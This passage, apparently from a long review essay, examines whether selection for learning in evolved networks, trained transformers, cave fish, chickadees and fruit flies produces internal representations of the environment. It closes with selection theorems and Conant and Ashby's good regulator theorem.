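The shapes of y's pieces come from evolution and are the same in every healthy member of the species. Arnold and colleagues call this innate correspondence, and suggest that it explains why rats learn some associations much more easily than others. Acquired correspondence forms within a lifetime, as when a rat learns the layout of a particular maze. Arnold and colleagues use the term "mental representation" only for acquired correspondence.

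### Agents that had to learn their own controls

To test the theory of innate correspondence, Arnold and colleagues evolved neural networks to control agents that collected food. They scrambled the connection between each network's outputs and the agent's movements, so a newborn agent could learn which signal moved it forward and which turned it left only by trying them. Each network had one set of neurons that controlled behaviour and another that changed the connections within the first set. For comparison, they also evolved networks without the scrambling and without the second set of neurons.

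The networks that had to learn varied less from one run to the next than the comparison networks. They used a small subset of the available neurons for behaviour, while the comparison networks used many. Single neurons specialised in choices between two actions. One, for example, responded positively when stepping forward would be a good move and negatively when turning left would be. If an agent turned left when it should have stepped forward, changing one connection from this neuron made it less likely to repeat the mistake and more likely to turn left when that was the correct move. Unlike the comparison networks, the learners' networks were also symmetrical, with mirror-image wiring for the left and right halves of the visual field.

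This is good evidence that the need to learn can change the structure that evolves, even when the target behaviour is the same. But the comparison networks had neither the need to learn nor neurons to learn with. Arnold and colleagues attribute the compactness to how the learning neurons worked, so some of the difference may come from simply having those neurons. A third group, with learning neurons but unscrambled controls, would have separated the two causes. The specialised neurons also distinguished situations only by the action each called for, so they corresponded more to the agent's choices than to things in the world.

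### Second-order learning and detour mazes

The theory so far explains correspondences that evolution builds in, but not a rat's map of a maze it has just explored. For this, Arnold and colleagues repeat the argument one level up. Second-order learning, B″, is change within a lifetime in the way a system learns:

B″ : (S, B′) → B′

Selection for learning favours a b that is easy to modify, so selection for second-order learning should favour an easily modified b′. Arnold and colleagues argue that such a b′ will work by acquiring correspondences with whatever environment the animal is in.

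Their main example is the detour maze that the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik used with rats in 1930. Three paths of different lengths lead from the start to the food, and the two shorter ones join before the end. A well-fed rat first explores the maze without eating. When it returns hungry, it usually takes the shortest path, which the experimenter may have blocked. If the block is before the junction, the rat should switch to the middle path. If it is after the junction, both shorter paths are blocked and the rat should take the longest. A rat that reliably chooses correctly without trying the alternatives seems to know how the paths are connected.

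Under the theory, the rat's response to the block is learning, because the sight of the block is a stimulus that changes its behaviour. The correct change depends on the layout of this particular maze, so exploring the maze must have altered how the rat learns from seeing a block, which is second-order learning. On this view, solving the maze proves that second-order learning has occurred, and we infer that the rat has a map because second-order learning would be so hard without one.

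But it is unclear how much the extra level explains. Storing a usable map changes how an animal will respond to a later obstacle, so it counts as second-order learning by these definitions. The claim that selection for second-order learning favours maps is then close to the claim that selection favours maps when animals need them. The detour maze would be another task, like the block task, in which memory has a direct benefit.

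Arnold and colleagues evolved networks to solve detour mazes on tiny grids, where agents could sense only whether neighbouring cells were open. They included simpler navigation tasks to get evolution started. The successful networks encoded the maze's layout in their connection weights or activity patterns, and all of them relied on circuits capable of second-order change.

However, the researchers had supplied uniform grids of neurons as building blocks, modelled on the rat hippocampus, and these made it easier for memory structures to evolve. The experiment therefore shows that evolution will use a map-like component when one is supplied, but not that it will produce one. Arnold and colleagues also predicted that first-order learning alone cannot solve the task, though they acknowledge that their failure to find such a solution doesn't prove that none exists. Other researchers have solved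 detour mazes with reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour according to reward, but as far as Arnold and colleagues know, those programs always had an extra mechanism for recording the maze's structure.

### Predicting a partner whose state changes

The third experiment had no built-in grids. *Evolution of Social Representation in Neural Networks* (Arnold, Suzuki and Arita, 2013) describes an early version in which one agent predicts another's actions. Both agents see the same environment, a string of three bits that changes at every step. The partner also has a "mental state" of three bits, and a randomly generated rule determines the best action for each combination of environment and mental state. The predicting agent never sees the mental state, but after each prediction it sees what its partner did. In one successful run of 500,000 generations, the prediction score averaged 0.974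 out of 1 over the last 1,000 generations. The best possible score without learning was 0.12. Some other runs failed.

In this version the partner's state stayed constant, so the agent only had to learn one fixed relation between environments and actions. *Using Second Order Learning to Evolve Social Representation (Theory of Mind)* (Arnold, Suzuki and Arita, 2015) compared this with a version in which the state changed frequently, one bit at a time. With three-bit strings, changing one bit can alter the correct prediction in all eight environments. A network that has learned eight separate predictions must relearn them, whereas a network that stores the partner's bits only has to update the bit that changed.

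The networks that evolved with changing partners stored the bits in small sets of connections, each specialised in an individual bit. The researchers could read and even modify single items of a network's knowledge about its partner. The networks described earlier, which predicted well with only fuzzy correspondence, had evolved with constant partners.

Of the three experiments, this one best supports the theory. Both groups had to gather information about a hidden state and use it, so the usefulness of that information cannot explain why only one group divided it into separate parts. But an agent with a frequently changing partner must also keep revising what it knows, so the size of the partner's changes is not the only difference between the groups. A version in which all the bits changed at random, just as often, would test whether the single-bit changes cause the separate encoding. If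 the theory is right, that encoding should weaken or disappear.

The gain from faster learning must still outweigh the overhead, and innate behaviour that learning never modifies should be unaffected. Arnold and colleagues note that any environment that rewards fast learning selects to some extent for second-order learning. This makes the pressure common, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because the theory includes no threshold for how strong the pressure has to be.

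### A test with gradient descent

Manir and Oates set out to confirm the theory without evolution in *Hierarchical Learning for Maze Navigation* (2025). They trained one network by gradient descent to label each square of a 10 × 10 maze as on or off the shortest path. They then trained a second network to adjust the first one's weights for mazes with blocked passages. Accuracy on three new mazes averaged 93.6% with the adjustments and 61% without them. The first network's internal states also resembled a map, in that the distances between its states for different squares correlated at 0.90 with the real distances between the squares.

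Manir and Oates's experiments don't support their conclusion that second-order learning promotes map-like representations. The network's inputs included the coordinates of every square, so its map may be little more than a copy of its inputs. When they replaced the inputs with random noise, the correlation fell to about zero. They also measured the correlation of 0.90 in the first network after its own training, before the second network had adjusted anything, so second-order learning cannot have caused it. In an experiment with larger mazes, they trained the internal states directly to preserve distances, so the map was part of measured performance. At most, the results suggest that having a map helps a network adapt.

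A network that labelled every square "off the path" would score 81% accuracy on an open 10 × 10 maze, because the shortest path between opposite corners covers 19 of the 100 squares. The adjusted network scored well above this baseline with coordinates, but averaged about 76% with noise.

### Goals that vary in modular ways

Kashtan and Alon tested a closely related idea in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005) by changing the goal over evolutionary time. Each network stayed fixed during its life, and mutation did the updating that learning does in Arnold and colleagues' theory. They evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on a "retina" four pixels wide and two high. Under one goal, a network had to report whether there was a target pattern on the left and another on the right. Under the other, a pattern on either side was enough. The two goals have the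 same sub-problems and differ only in how the answers are combined.

With a single fixed goal, the networks evolved tangled connections. When the goal switched back and forth every few generations, they evolved one module for each side of the retina and a small final part that combined the results. A module is a group of units with more connections among themselves than chance would produce. Only the final part had to change at each switch. As Arnold and colleagues' theory would predict, each part of the problem had its own part of the network. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, later found the same effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically, and used it to suggest why varying goals can also speed up evolution. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* notes that under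 a constant goal, even a network that starts out modular rapidly evolves connections that make it fitter and less modular.

But the effect may not be robust. A team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried to repeat the retina experiment and reported in *Introduction* that they had mostly failed. Their networks were not modular under either fixed or varying goals, whatever mutation rate, population size or selection method they used. They had not copied the original procedure exactly, and they did not try to repeat Kashtan and Alon's experiment with evolved logic circuits. Still, an effect that is supposed to explain modularity throughout biology shouldn't depend on the details of the procedure.

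The team's suggested explanation also matters for Arnold and colleagues' theory. If the goal switches between the same two options thousands of times, evolution can find a tangled network that is one small change away from solving either. Such a network adapts to that switch at least as well as a modular one would. Modules should help more when each new goal is unfamiliar but built from familiar sub-problems, so the team proposed drawing goals from a large set and never repeating one. The same problem could arise in any experiment where the changes are few and predictable.

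Some evidence for this worry comes from Avida, the system of self-copying programs in which a counter evolved. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* (Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria, 2019) compared programs that evolved in static environments with programs that evolved in environments that cycled between conditions. In the cycling environments, more of the possible single mutations switched a program to different abilities without harming it, so selection had favoured genomes that were easy to change. But in the harshest environments, the genomes had accumulated disabled code from earlier adaptations that could be reactivated. These populations switched fastest between familiar conditions but adapted less well to entirely new ones than populations from milder cycles did. Leftovers from old solutions can therefore make a system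 easy to change without giving it a structure that mirrors the environment.

Modularity may not require changing goals. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that modules evolve when a single genotype has to produce several patterns of gene activity in different conditions, such as different parts of the body, without one pattern disrupting another. In the simulations of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, targets alternated over time, but modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the target changed.

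### Networks that learn from examples in their input

Language models provide a larger test of whether training a network to learn changes its internal structure. Given a few examples of a task in a prompt, a model can often apply the same rule to a new case without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. Gradient descent and the processing of a single prompt correspond here to evolution and a lifetime. The loss includes errors the network makes while it is still inferring the task, so training directly rewards learning.

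To study this under controlled conditions, researchers train transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial tasks. In a common version, each task is a hidden list of numbers β. The network sees several inputs x with their outputs y = β·x plus noise, and must predict the output for another x. It can do this by memorising the β of every training task and working out which one fits the examples, or by using a general method that estimates β directly from the examples and so also works for new tasks.

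Whether a model memorises its training tasks or learns a general method depends on how varied those tasks are. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorisation to a general method across several kinds of task and experimental conditions. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied task diversity by a means other than the number of tasks, and again found a transition to a solution that worked across the whole space of tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a sharp transition persists when the training tasks share structure. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), training loss fell steadily with either 10 or 100 training tasks, but loss on new tasks fell throughout with 100 and rose with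 10.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences that moved between ten states and examined the circuits they learned. Each sequence followed one of K tables, which gave the probability of moving from any state to any other. The general method is to count which states have followed the current one so far in the sequence. The transformers did this with a two-step circuit. The first layer linked each state to the one before it, and the second found earlier occurrences of the current state and read off what came next. The memorising method used a different circuit, which pooled evidence from the whole sequence into an internal summary of which table applied, then retrieved that table from the weights.

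Both methods involve representations. The memorising circuit has something like innate correspondence, since its weights contain the tables before any sequence begins, and it also has an internal state that stands for the current table. The general circuit must learn about the table from each sequence. So in this experiment, the variety of tasks determined which kind of correspondence the network used, rather than whether it had any.

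The circuit the network ended up using depended on two thresholds in K. Below the lower threshold, it used the memorising circuit. Between the two, the general circuit formed first but memorisation eventually replaced it, after a delay that grew roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)² as K approached the upper threshold, K₂. Above K₂, the general circuit remained for as long as training continued. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to which circuit forms faster, and the upper one to the limited number of tables the network can store and retrieve.

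This result is difficult to reconcile with the view that networks adopt whichever structure scores best. Memorisation needs a shorter sequence to predict well, so it gives a lower training loss than the general method for any finite K. Training builds the general circuit because it improves on what the network did before. But the circuit persists only because training hasn't yet produced the memorising circuit, or because the network lacks the capacity for it. The general circuit's success on new tasks doesn't affect the training loss.

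Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether the shift requires any change in internal structure. They studied kernel machines, which predict outputs by comparing a new input with the training examples, using a similarity measure that the researcher fixes beforehand. These machines can't develop new internal features or circuits. Yet with more training examples, they too came close to the general method before shifting to memorisation.

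Turnbull and Simon explain this using the formula for perfect memorisation, which averages the training tasks with the weights

w = exp(−(1/2ε²) Σ (yᵢ − β·xᵢ)²)

where ε is the size of the noise and the sum runs over the examples in the input. A training task whose β fits those examples badly gets almost no weight. This function is complicated, and kernel machines learn its simpler components first. The components up to the third degree, which involve products of at most three input numbers, happen to be close to the general method. In this setting, then, the general method is an unfinished version of memorisation.

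The kernel machine results are compatible with what Gibson and colleagues found inside transformers, though the two studies used different tasks. The results are also another example of the second premise of the black-box objection, because systems with very different internal structures went through the same shift from memorising to generalising. That shift alone therefore doesn't show that a network has developed a new internal structure. Turnbull and Simon also trained transformers, and substantially delayed memorisation without adding tasks by changing the statistics of the training tasks so that the set more closely resembled a sample from a bell curve. They conclude that this resemblance, rather than the number of tasks, matters for generalisation.

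## What living organisms show

Arnold and colleagues compared networks without representations to an eyeless species that evolved in the dark. The best-studied animal of this kind is the Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, a fish with a sighted form in surface waters and a blind form in caves. But the cave fish's ancestors had eyes and lost them, so these fish are evidence about what happens to a structure that stops being useful, and much weaker evidence about whether it could have arisen without a use.

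### Eyes lost in caves

*Trade-offs in cavefish sensory capacity* recounts that Darwin thought useless eyes could do a cave animal little harm and attributed their loss to disuse. Later biologists explained the loss by neutral mutation. In the dark, a mutation that damages the eye no longer lowers fitness, so such mutations can spread by chance. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* notes that most researchers favoured this account until genetic and developmental studies began to support adaptive ones. One adaptive account is that eyes waste energy, and another is that the genes that improve other senses also shrink the eyes.

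Cave fish save energy by having no daily metabolic rhythm, as well as by losing their eyes. In *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014) measured the metabolism of surface fish and cave fish at a fixed swimming speed. Surface fish used more oxygen during what would have been daytime, even in constant darkness, but cave fish had no such rhythm. With each form in its natural lighting, the lack of a rhythm saved cave fish 27% of the energy that surface fish used. This suggests that saving energy is an advantage in caves, but the 27% is not a measure of the energy that vision uses.

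It is also uncertain whether the caves are short of food. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* reports that Breder, perhaps the most experienced observer of these fish in caves, doubted that they were, although conditions may have been different when the fish first arrived. Another blind cave fish, a knifefish of the genus *Eigenmannia*, navigates by generating an electric field, which can use up to a quarter of a fish's energy. According to *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes*, the cave fish produce stronger fields on average than nearby surface fish. Animals that can use this much energy are probably not starving, so their eyes more likely decayed through neutral change. The same may not be true of the tetra, because the knifefish's surface relatives already had small eyes and relied mainly on the electric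 sense.

In *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae are independent from eye loss* (2014), Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues tested whether smaller eyes help young tetras catch food in the dark. They crossed cave fish with surface fish and bred a second generation that carried different mixes of the two forms' genes. Hybrids with smaller eyes were no better at catching prey. This counts against one possible advantage of eye loss, but it doesn't rule out energy savings or benefits later in life.

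Different parts of the same animal may have changed for different reasons. *Brain Transcriptomics Reveals Molecular Mechanisms of Cave Adaptation in Triplophysa Loaches* found that genes for vision were less active and genes for smell were more active in a blind cave loach. It attributes the lower activity partly to neutral decay and the higher activity to selection.

Both the neutral and the adaptive accounts predict that a useless eye will disappear, so cave fish fit the idea that complex structures need a benefit to persist. The accounts differ on a useless structure that uses almost no energy. It could last a long time if structures are lost because of the energy they use, but if they are lost because mutations accumulate, it will decay anyway, and faster if many genes are needed to build it.

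### Memory in birds that store food

Memory for places is closer to an internal representation than an eye is. Mountain chickadees, small songbirds of western North America, hide tens of thousands of food items each autumn and depend on them in winter. A bird's memory of a hiding place is a representation if it guides the search for food.

Researchers at the University of Nevada, Reno, test this memory in the wild with arrays of eight feeders. Each bird wears a leg band with an electronic tag, and only one feeder opens for it. The researchers count how many wrong feeders the bird visits before the right one. A bird that tried the feeders in random order without repeating any would average 3.5 errors. Every bird gets a seed at the end of each trial, however many mistakes it makes, so the experiment doesn't help good learners survive by feeding them more.

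The team began with survival through a bird's first winter, the most dangerous period of its life. University of Nevada, Reno's *Natural selection and spatial memory link shown in mountain chickadee research* reports that adults did better than first-year birds on tests of spatial memory. Birds tested in their first year and again as adults did not improve, so experience didn't explain the difference. The young birds that survived the winter had also performed better than those that died. These results suggest that adults remember better because many of the birds with poor memories are already dead.

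Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues then followed 227 birds throughout their lives (*Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees*, 2024). Their model predicted a lifespan of 3.1 years for the birds with the best spatial memory and 1.2 years for those with the worst. A pair raises one brood a year from about seven eggs, so two extra years could mean 14 more offspring. The association remained when the researchers left out the birds that died in their first winter.

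Because memory ability was not randomly assigned, better health might explain why some birds both learned better and lived longer. However, Welklin and colleagues also gave the birds a reversal learning task, in which the rewarding feeder changed and the birds had to stop visiting the old one. Performance on this task did not predict lifespan and was unrelated to performance on the first task. Poor health would presumably have affected performance on both tasks. The researchers acknowledge that a non-spatial test, such as learning a colour, would have been a useful further control.

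As expected, chickadees from places with harsher winters have a larger hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, with more neurons. Birds that store food also have a larger hippocampus than species that don't, according to Science Trends' *Food-Caching And Spatial Cognition*. Experience could cause some of these differences, since *Adding the neuro to cognition* reports that the hippocampus of food-storing birds grows as they store food.

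Selection can change memory over generations only if the differences are inherited. Branch, Semenov and colleagues (2022), in *The genetic basis of spatial cognitive variation in a food-caching bird*, compared the genomes of 22 of the best performers with those of 20 of the worst. They estimated that genes explained 92% of the variation, but warned that the sample was small and that the method can overestimate. They had almost no success predicting individual birds' performance from their genes. Semenov, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Genes and gene networks underlying spatial cognition in food-caching chickadees*, repeated the analysis with 162 genomes and found associations near 97 genes, many of them involved in how connections between neurons change. In many cases the rare version of a gene went with worse memory, which suggests that some of the variation comes from slightly harmful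 mutations that selection is still removing.

Evidence from other species is less consistent. In *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird*, Vámos, McCallum and Shaw (2025) report mixed results from the few studies of inherited cognitive differences in wild animals. Comparisons between food-storing and non-storing species have also been inconclusive, and *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* explains that such species differ in many other ways that could affect their scores. Comparisons within one species of chickadee are therefore stronger evidence.

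The survival figures are good evidence that selection favours better spatial memory, but they don't show whether it favours specific correspondence, because they don't show how a chickadee's memory is organised. The birds don't need a separate memory for every item they hide. *Flexible use of memory by food-caching birds* found that each chickadee had stable preferences for certain sites, which helped it find food without remembering what was in each one. Memory was one strategy among several, much as van Dartel and colleagues' agents could use their surroundings instead of an internal record.

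### Flies that evolved to learn

Fruit flies breed fast enough for experimenters to impose selection, which chickadee researchers can only observe. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, describes an experiment with eight selected populations and eight controls. In each generation, 150 flies from each population could lay eggs on either an orange or a pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one of the jellies in the selected populations' cages contained bitter quinine, which flies can taste but not smell. The flies then spent two more three-hour periods with fresh jellies without quinine. Mery bred the next generation from eggs laid in the last period on the flavor of jelly that had not contained quinine.

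A fly that remembered which fruit to avoid had more offspring. The fruit made bitter with quinine alternated between generations, so an inborn preference for either fruit would help in one generation and hurt in the next. From about generation 15, the selected flies clearly avoided the fruit that had been bitter, while flies in the control populations, which were never exposed to quinine, showed no such change. Later tests found that the selected flies learned faster and remembered for longer, and that they had not simply become better at tasting quinine or telling the fruits apart.

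The selected flies' memory guided where they laid their eggs hours after the quinine was gone, so it counts as a representation. Control flies could also learn the association with enough training, so selection improved a memory that already existed. The experiment is therefore evidence about how selection strengthens representations, not about how they first appear.

Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, mentions another experiment that tried to select flies for avoiding an odour previously paired with a mechanical shock. The selection produced no response. This is a counterexample in living animals to the suggestion that representation will arise wherever it is beneficial, as the many populations of simulated agents that never mastered the block task were in simulation.

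Flies selected for better learning also competed less well as larvae and lived shorter lives. Kawecki describes a test in which larvae from the selected and control populations each competed for scarce food with larvae of a white-eyed strain. Control flies made up about 80% of the survivors, compared with about 55% for selected flies. Selected females lived 15% shorter lives than control females, and selected males 10% shorter lives than control males. The trade-off also held in reverse. Flies that had evolved on very poor food learned less well, and Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning ability and longevity* that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young.

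These trade-offs help to explain why wild flies had not already evolved to learn better. They may not be as strong in every species. In *What are the costs of learning?*, Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019) found only modest trade-offs in parasitic wasps that learned quickly. A trade-off also needn't come from a shared energy budget, since a gene that improves memory might damage something else for reasons unrelated to energy.

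A species' ability to learn can decline when learning no longer helps it reproduce. Zimmer (2014), in *The New York Times*, reported an experiment by Hollis and Kawecki in which each male fly was paired with a single female, so males no longer had to compete for mates. After a few dozen generations, the males had become worse at learning. The flies are a better parallel to a lost representation than cave fish are, because they lost some of their ability to store and use information. New harmful mutations also had little time to accumulate, so selection against some disadvantage of learning seems the likelier cause.

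### Readiness to learn some things and not others

Selection can also affect what an animal learns most easily. In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling found that rats learned to avoid a sweet-tasting solution when drinking it was followed by sickness, but not when it was followed by a shock to the feet. *"Prepared learning" in bats* (2016) explains that the pattern is reversed for sights and sounds. A rat quickly associates a new sound with a shock but is slow to associate it with feeling sick.

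Psychologists at the time widely assumed that learning followed the same general laws whatever the animal was learning about. Garcia's rats were a serious problem for this view because they could learn about both the taste and the shock but did not readily connect the two. The bias makes sense in the wild, where food often causes sickness and sounds rarely do. Arnold and colleagues explain this kind of bias by innate correspondence.

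The rat experiments don't show how the bias evolved. The biologists Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens therefore evolved a similar bias in fruit flies. They varied how reliably a colour or an odour predicted a bitter taste, and the flies came to learn more readily from whichever cue had been reliable for their ancestors.

Selection in Mery's experiment had a much broader effect. Flies selected on orange and pineapple also learned better with apple and tomato. Kawecki reports that they were even better at associating odours with mechanical shock, which involves a different sense and requires no action from the fly during training. The two results are compatible. In Mery's experiment the bitter fruit alternated, so neither fruit was a dependable cue and flies benefited from learning well about both. In the other experiment only one kind of cue was dependable, so flies benefited from favouring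 it. In each case the flies' learning came to reflect what stayed constant across generations, as the theory of selection for learning would predict.

But a bias in learning need not involve any new internal model. Heyes (2003), in *Four Routes of Cognitive Evolution*, distinguishes changes to a cognitive mechanism from changes to the information that reaches it. Heyes compares the mechanism to a stomach, which can yield more energy because its enzymes have changed or because the animal has evolved better teeth. Rats might associate taste with sickness because they have a specialised mechanism for food, or because signals from the tongue and gut happen to arrive at the same place. Heyes suggests that even the spatial memory of food-storing birds may owe more to changed input than to a changed mechanism. Behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right, for the reason Dickins gave about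 detecting cheats.

### The environmental complexity thesis

In the 1990s the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that the function of cognition is to enable an organism to deal with complexity in its environment, a view called the environmental complexity thesis. An environment is complex in this sense if it can be in many different states that matter to the organism. A fixed response is enough if conditions never change, but when they do, an animal can gain by finding out which state its environment is in.

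Variety alone isn't sufficient, because the animal also needs good enough information. Suppose that food is on the left 80% of the time and on the right 20% of the time, and that both mistakes are equally bad. An animal that always goes left succeeds 80% of the time. If a cue is right only 75% of the time, whichever side the food is on, an animal that follows it does worse than one that always goes left, even without counting the resources its nerve cells use. *Nematode mind* gives a similar condition for learning, which selection favours when the environment varies within a generation but remains fairly predictable.

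One objection to Godfrey-Smith's thesis is that organisms deal with much complexity without cognition. Kawecki notes that many birds start courting when the days lengthen, a response that evolution has fixed in advance. Heyes describes how the immune system copes with millions of possible pathogens by mutating and multiplying the cells that recognise them. The thesis can accommodate such cases, since a claim about what cognition is for doesn't imply that complexity always produces it. But the thesis then gives little help in predicting where cognition will evolve.

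Organisms also change their environments, so they partly determine the complexity they face. The related cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts that flexible animals should survive better in unpredictable conditions, but Welklin and colleagues found no benefit in chickadees from reversal learning, a common measure of flexibility. They suggest that chickadees make their own winters more predictable by storing food and remembering where it is. If so, memory partly reduces the complexity that is supposed to explain it.

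It is also hard to decide how complex an environment is. A dark cave is visually very simple, yet cave tetras have extra taste buds and larger brain regions for smell. If researchers count only the variety that matters to the animal, they can usually find some complexity to match whatever ability it has. The thesis becomes testable when they measure a particular kind of variation before looking at the ability, as Dunlap and Stephens did by controlling how reliable each cue was.

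### By-products and neutral complexity

The flies' improved learning about shocks was a by-product, since nothing in their selection rewarded it. They also remembered odours better after 24 hours, although selection had required them to remember for only about six hours. Kawecki makes the same point about people, who can ride bicycles and solve differential equations although neither skill helped their Stone Age ancestors to reproduce. Such cases contradict the claim that every cognitive ability exists because of its own benefit, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that each ability results from some benefit, since selection on another kind of learning improved the flies' learning about shocks.

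An ability can also come from development. Heyes uses the example of ancient Chinese silk workers, whose fingernails had zigzag ends that helped them tease out the fibres. They had learned to clip their nails that way, and no gene for zigzag nails had spread among them. Likewise, a brain region may respond selectively to one kind of object because of the individual's experience, even if evolution produced the capacity to learn.

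The most radical alternative is that complexity can build up without any benefit. Biologists call one version of this constructive neutral evolution. For example, a neural circuit might do a job alone until, by chance, a second circuit that could take over part of the job becomes connected to it. The connection makes no difference to behaviour. A mutation then damages the first circuit. This would normally be harmful, but the second circuit compensates, so the mutation can spread. The animal now needs both circuits to do what one did before, so losing the second would be harmful, even though gaining it brought no benefit.

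Because of this possibility, damage experiments can't establish that a circuit was ever beneficial. If disabling a circuit ruins an animal's behaviour, the animal needs the circuit now, but the circuit may never have improved anything. The same applies to networks whose score falls when a state is removed. The mechanism is plausible, though the usual examples involve molecules. It is a poor explanation for a close match between a brain and the world, because chance might add a second circuit but is very unlikely to also make that circuit's activity track the location of hidden food.

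Several kinds of evidence could distinguish these explanations in a nervous system:

- If a structure evolved for a particular benefit, populations that evolve without that benefit should tend to lose it, as the monogamous flies lost some of their ability to learn. Variation in the structure should also predict success on the task it serves more strongly than success on others, as spatial memory did in chickadees.
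- If it is a by-product, selecting for something else should be enough to produce it. Crosses can help here too, because they separate traits that normally occur together. Espinasa and colleagues used hybrids in this way to separate small eyes from the other features of cave fish.
- If it comes from development, it should vary with individual experience even among animals with similar genes.
- If it is neutral complexity, a simpler ancestral arrangement should work just as well at no greater cost. Reconstructing one is possible for some proteins, but far harder for a brain.

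Selection leaves statistical traces in DNA, which can provide further clues. A common test compares mutations that alter a protein with mutations that don't. Semenov and colleagues found that 99% of the variants associated with memory in chickadees lay outside the protein-coding parts of genes, so this test would miss them.

### How far the analogy with training goes

In both animals and trained networks, performance determines which changes survive, and a change that survives for one reason can bring others with it. The flies' shock learning is similar to what Ravichander and colleagues found in their networks, which contained information about tense that their task never required.

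The most important difference is what counts as performance. Mery contrasts two ways to breed better learners. An experimenter can score each fly's learning and breed only from the best, so no other trait affects selection. In Mery's own experiment, flies contributed to the next generation by laying eggs in the right place, so a memory improvement that reduced egg-laying too much would not have spread. Ordinary machine training resembles the first method, because the loss usually includes no penalty for the amount of activity or wiring the network needs.

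All of a brain's demands on the body can affect an animal's survival. Kawecki notes that the human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, and as much as half in infants. Unlike an artificial network, an animal also has to survive while its brain grows, and a brain that demands too much can kill it before it matures. The selected fly larvae did worse at this stage.

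A stated score makes trained networks easier to study, because researchers know exactly what the training rewarded, whereas biologists must infer a trait's benefit from survival and reproduction and may infer the wrong one. But an animal's fitness depends on how it handles new situations. Each generation of chickadees faces a different winter and hides its food in different places, so a bird that could only repeat what had worked for its parents would starve. Generalising therefore contributes directly to fitness, while a network can reach a low loss on a fixed set of training examples by memorising them.

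Evolution also has far less room to store information. Kawecki puts the number of neurons in the human brain at about 10¹¹. Identifying one of them takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so listing one connection for each neuron would take about 3.7 trillion bits. The human genome has roughly 3 billion letters and, at two bits each, can hold about 6 billion bits, some 600 times too few. Genes therefore can't specify every connection in the brain. They encode rules for growth and learning, and the animal's experience determines much of the rest.

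Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, because it adjusts every weight in the network directly. Most of the simulated evolution experiments don't have one either, because they mutate the weights themselves. A repeated or orderly structure in a brain might exist because a short set of genetic instructions can produce it, even if a messier one would work equally well. This can't explain such a structure in a network whose weights were each set separately. Another difference is that a trained network keeps whatever its training put into its weights, whereas a chickadee doesn't inherit its parents' memories of where they hid their food. Training takes the place of both evolution and individual learning, so it is hard to say whether a structure found in a network corresponds to something an animal inherits or something it learns.

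Useless by-products and leftovers should also last longer in trained networks than in animals. Mutation keeps damaging an animal's genes, so any structure that selection doesn't maintain will eventually decay, even if it doesn't reduce fitness. Plain gradient descent changes a weight only when doing so would change the loss, so a part of the network that has no effect on the loss stays as it is, however long training continues. The persistence of a structure is therefore weaker evidence of usefulness in a network than in an animal.

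## Theorems that derive internal structure from performance

Experiments can show that a particular animal or network has a representation, but not that every system doing the same job would need one. A selection theorem is a proof that any system that performs well enough on some class of tasks must have a certain internal property. *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021) proposed searching for such proofs as a way to understand agents shaped by natural selection, machine learning or economic competition. Such a proof would partly answer the black-box objection that many structures can produce the same behaviour, because it may establish what those structures have in common.

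### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to prove that a brain has to model its environment to keep its owner alive. In their set-up, a system is in some state s, a regulator responds with r, and s and r together determine an outcome z. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), is as low as possible. Only the constancy of the outcome matters, so a thermostat that always kept a room at 45°C would be a perfect regulator.

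They prove that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state in the same way, so that r = h(s) for some function h. Suppose that in one state a regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. It could make the outcomes less varied by more often choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall, so it isn't one of the best regulators. All of a best regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one of these responses for each state leaves the outcomes unchanged and makes the regulator simpler.

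Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its responses are the system's states passed through h. But h can be constant. Suppose the outcome depends only on whether the regulator turns on a switch. A regulator that always leaves the switch off produces constant outcomes, and h maps every state to "off", so the regulator's responses carry no information about the system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *General agents contain world models* and argue that the theorem establishes only that the regulator's policy is deterministic. Even that holds only for the simplest regulators. Conant and Ashby accept that others, which they call unnecessarily complex, may do equally well without being models.

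A comment on *Clarifying the agent like structure problem* gives a black hole as an extreme example of control without a model. The black hole steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states, but it contains no world model or search process.

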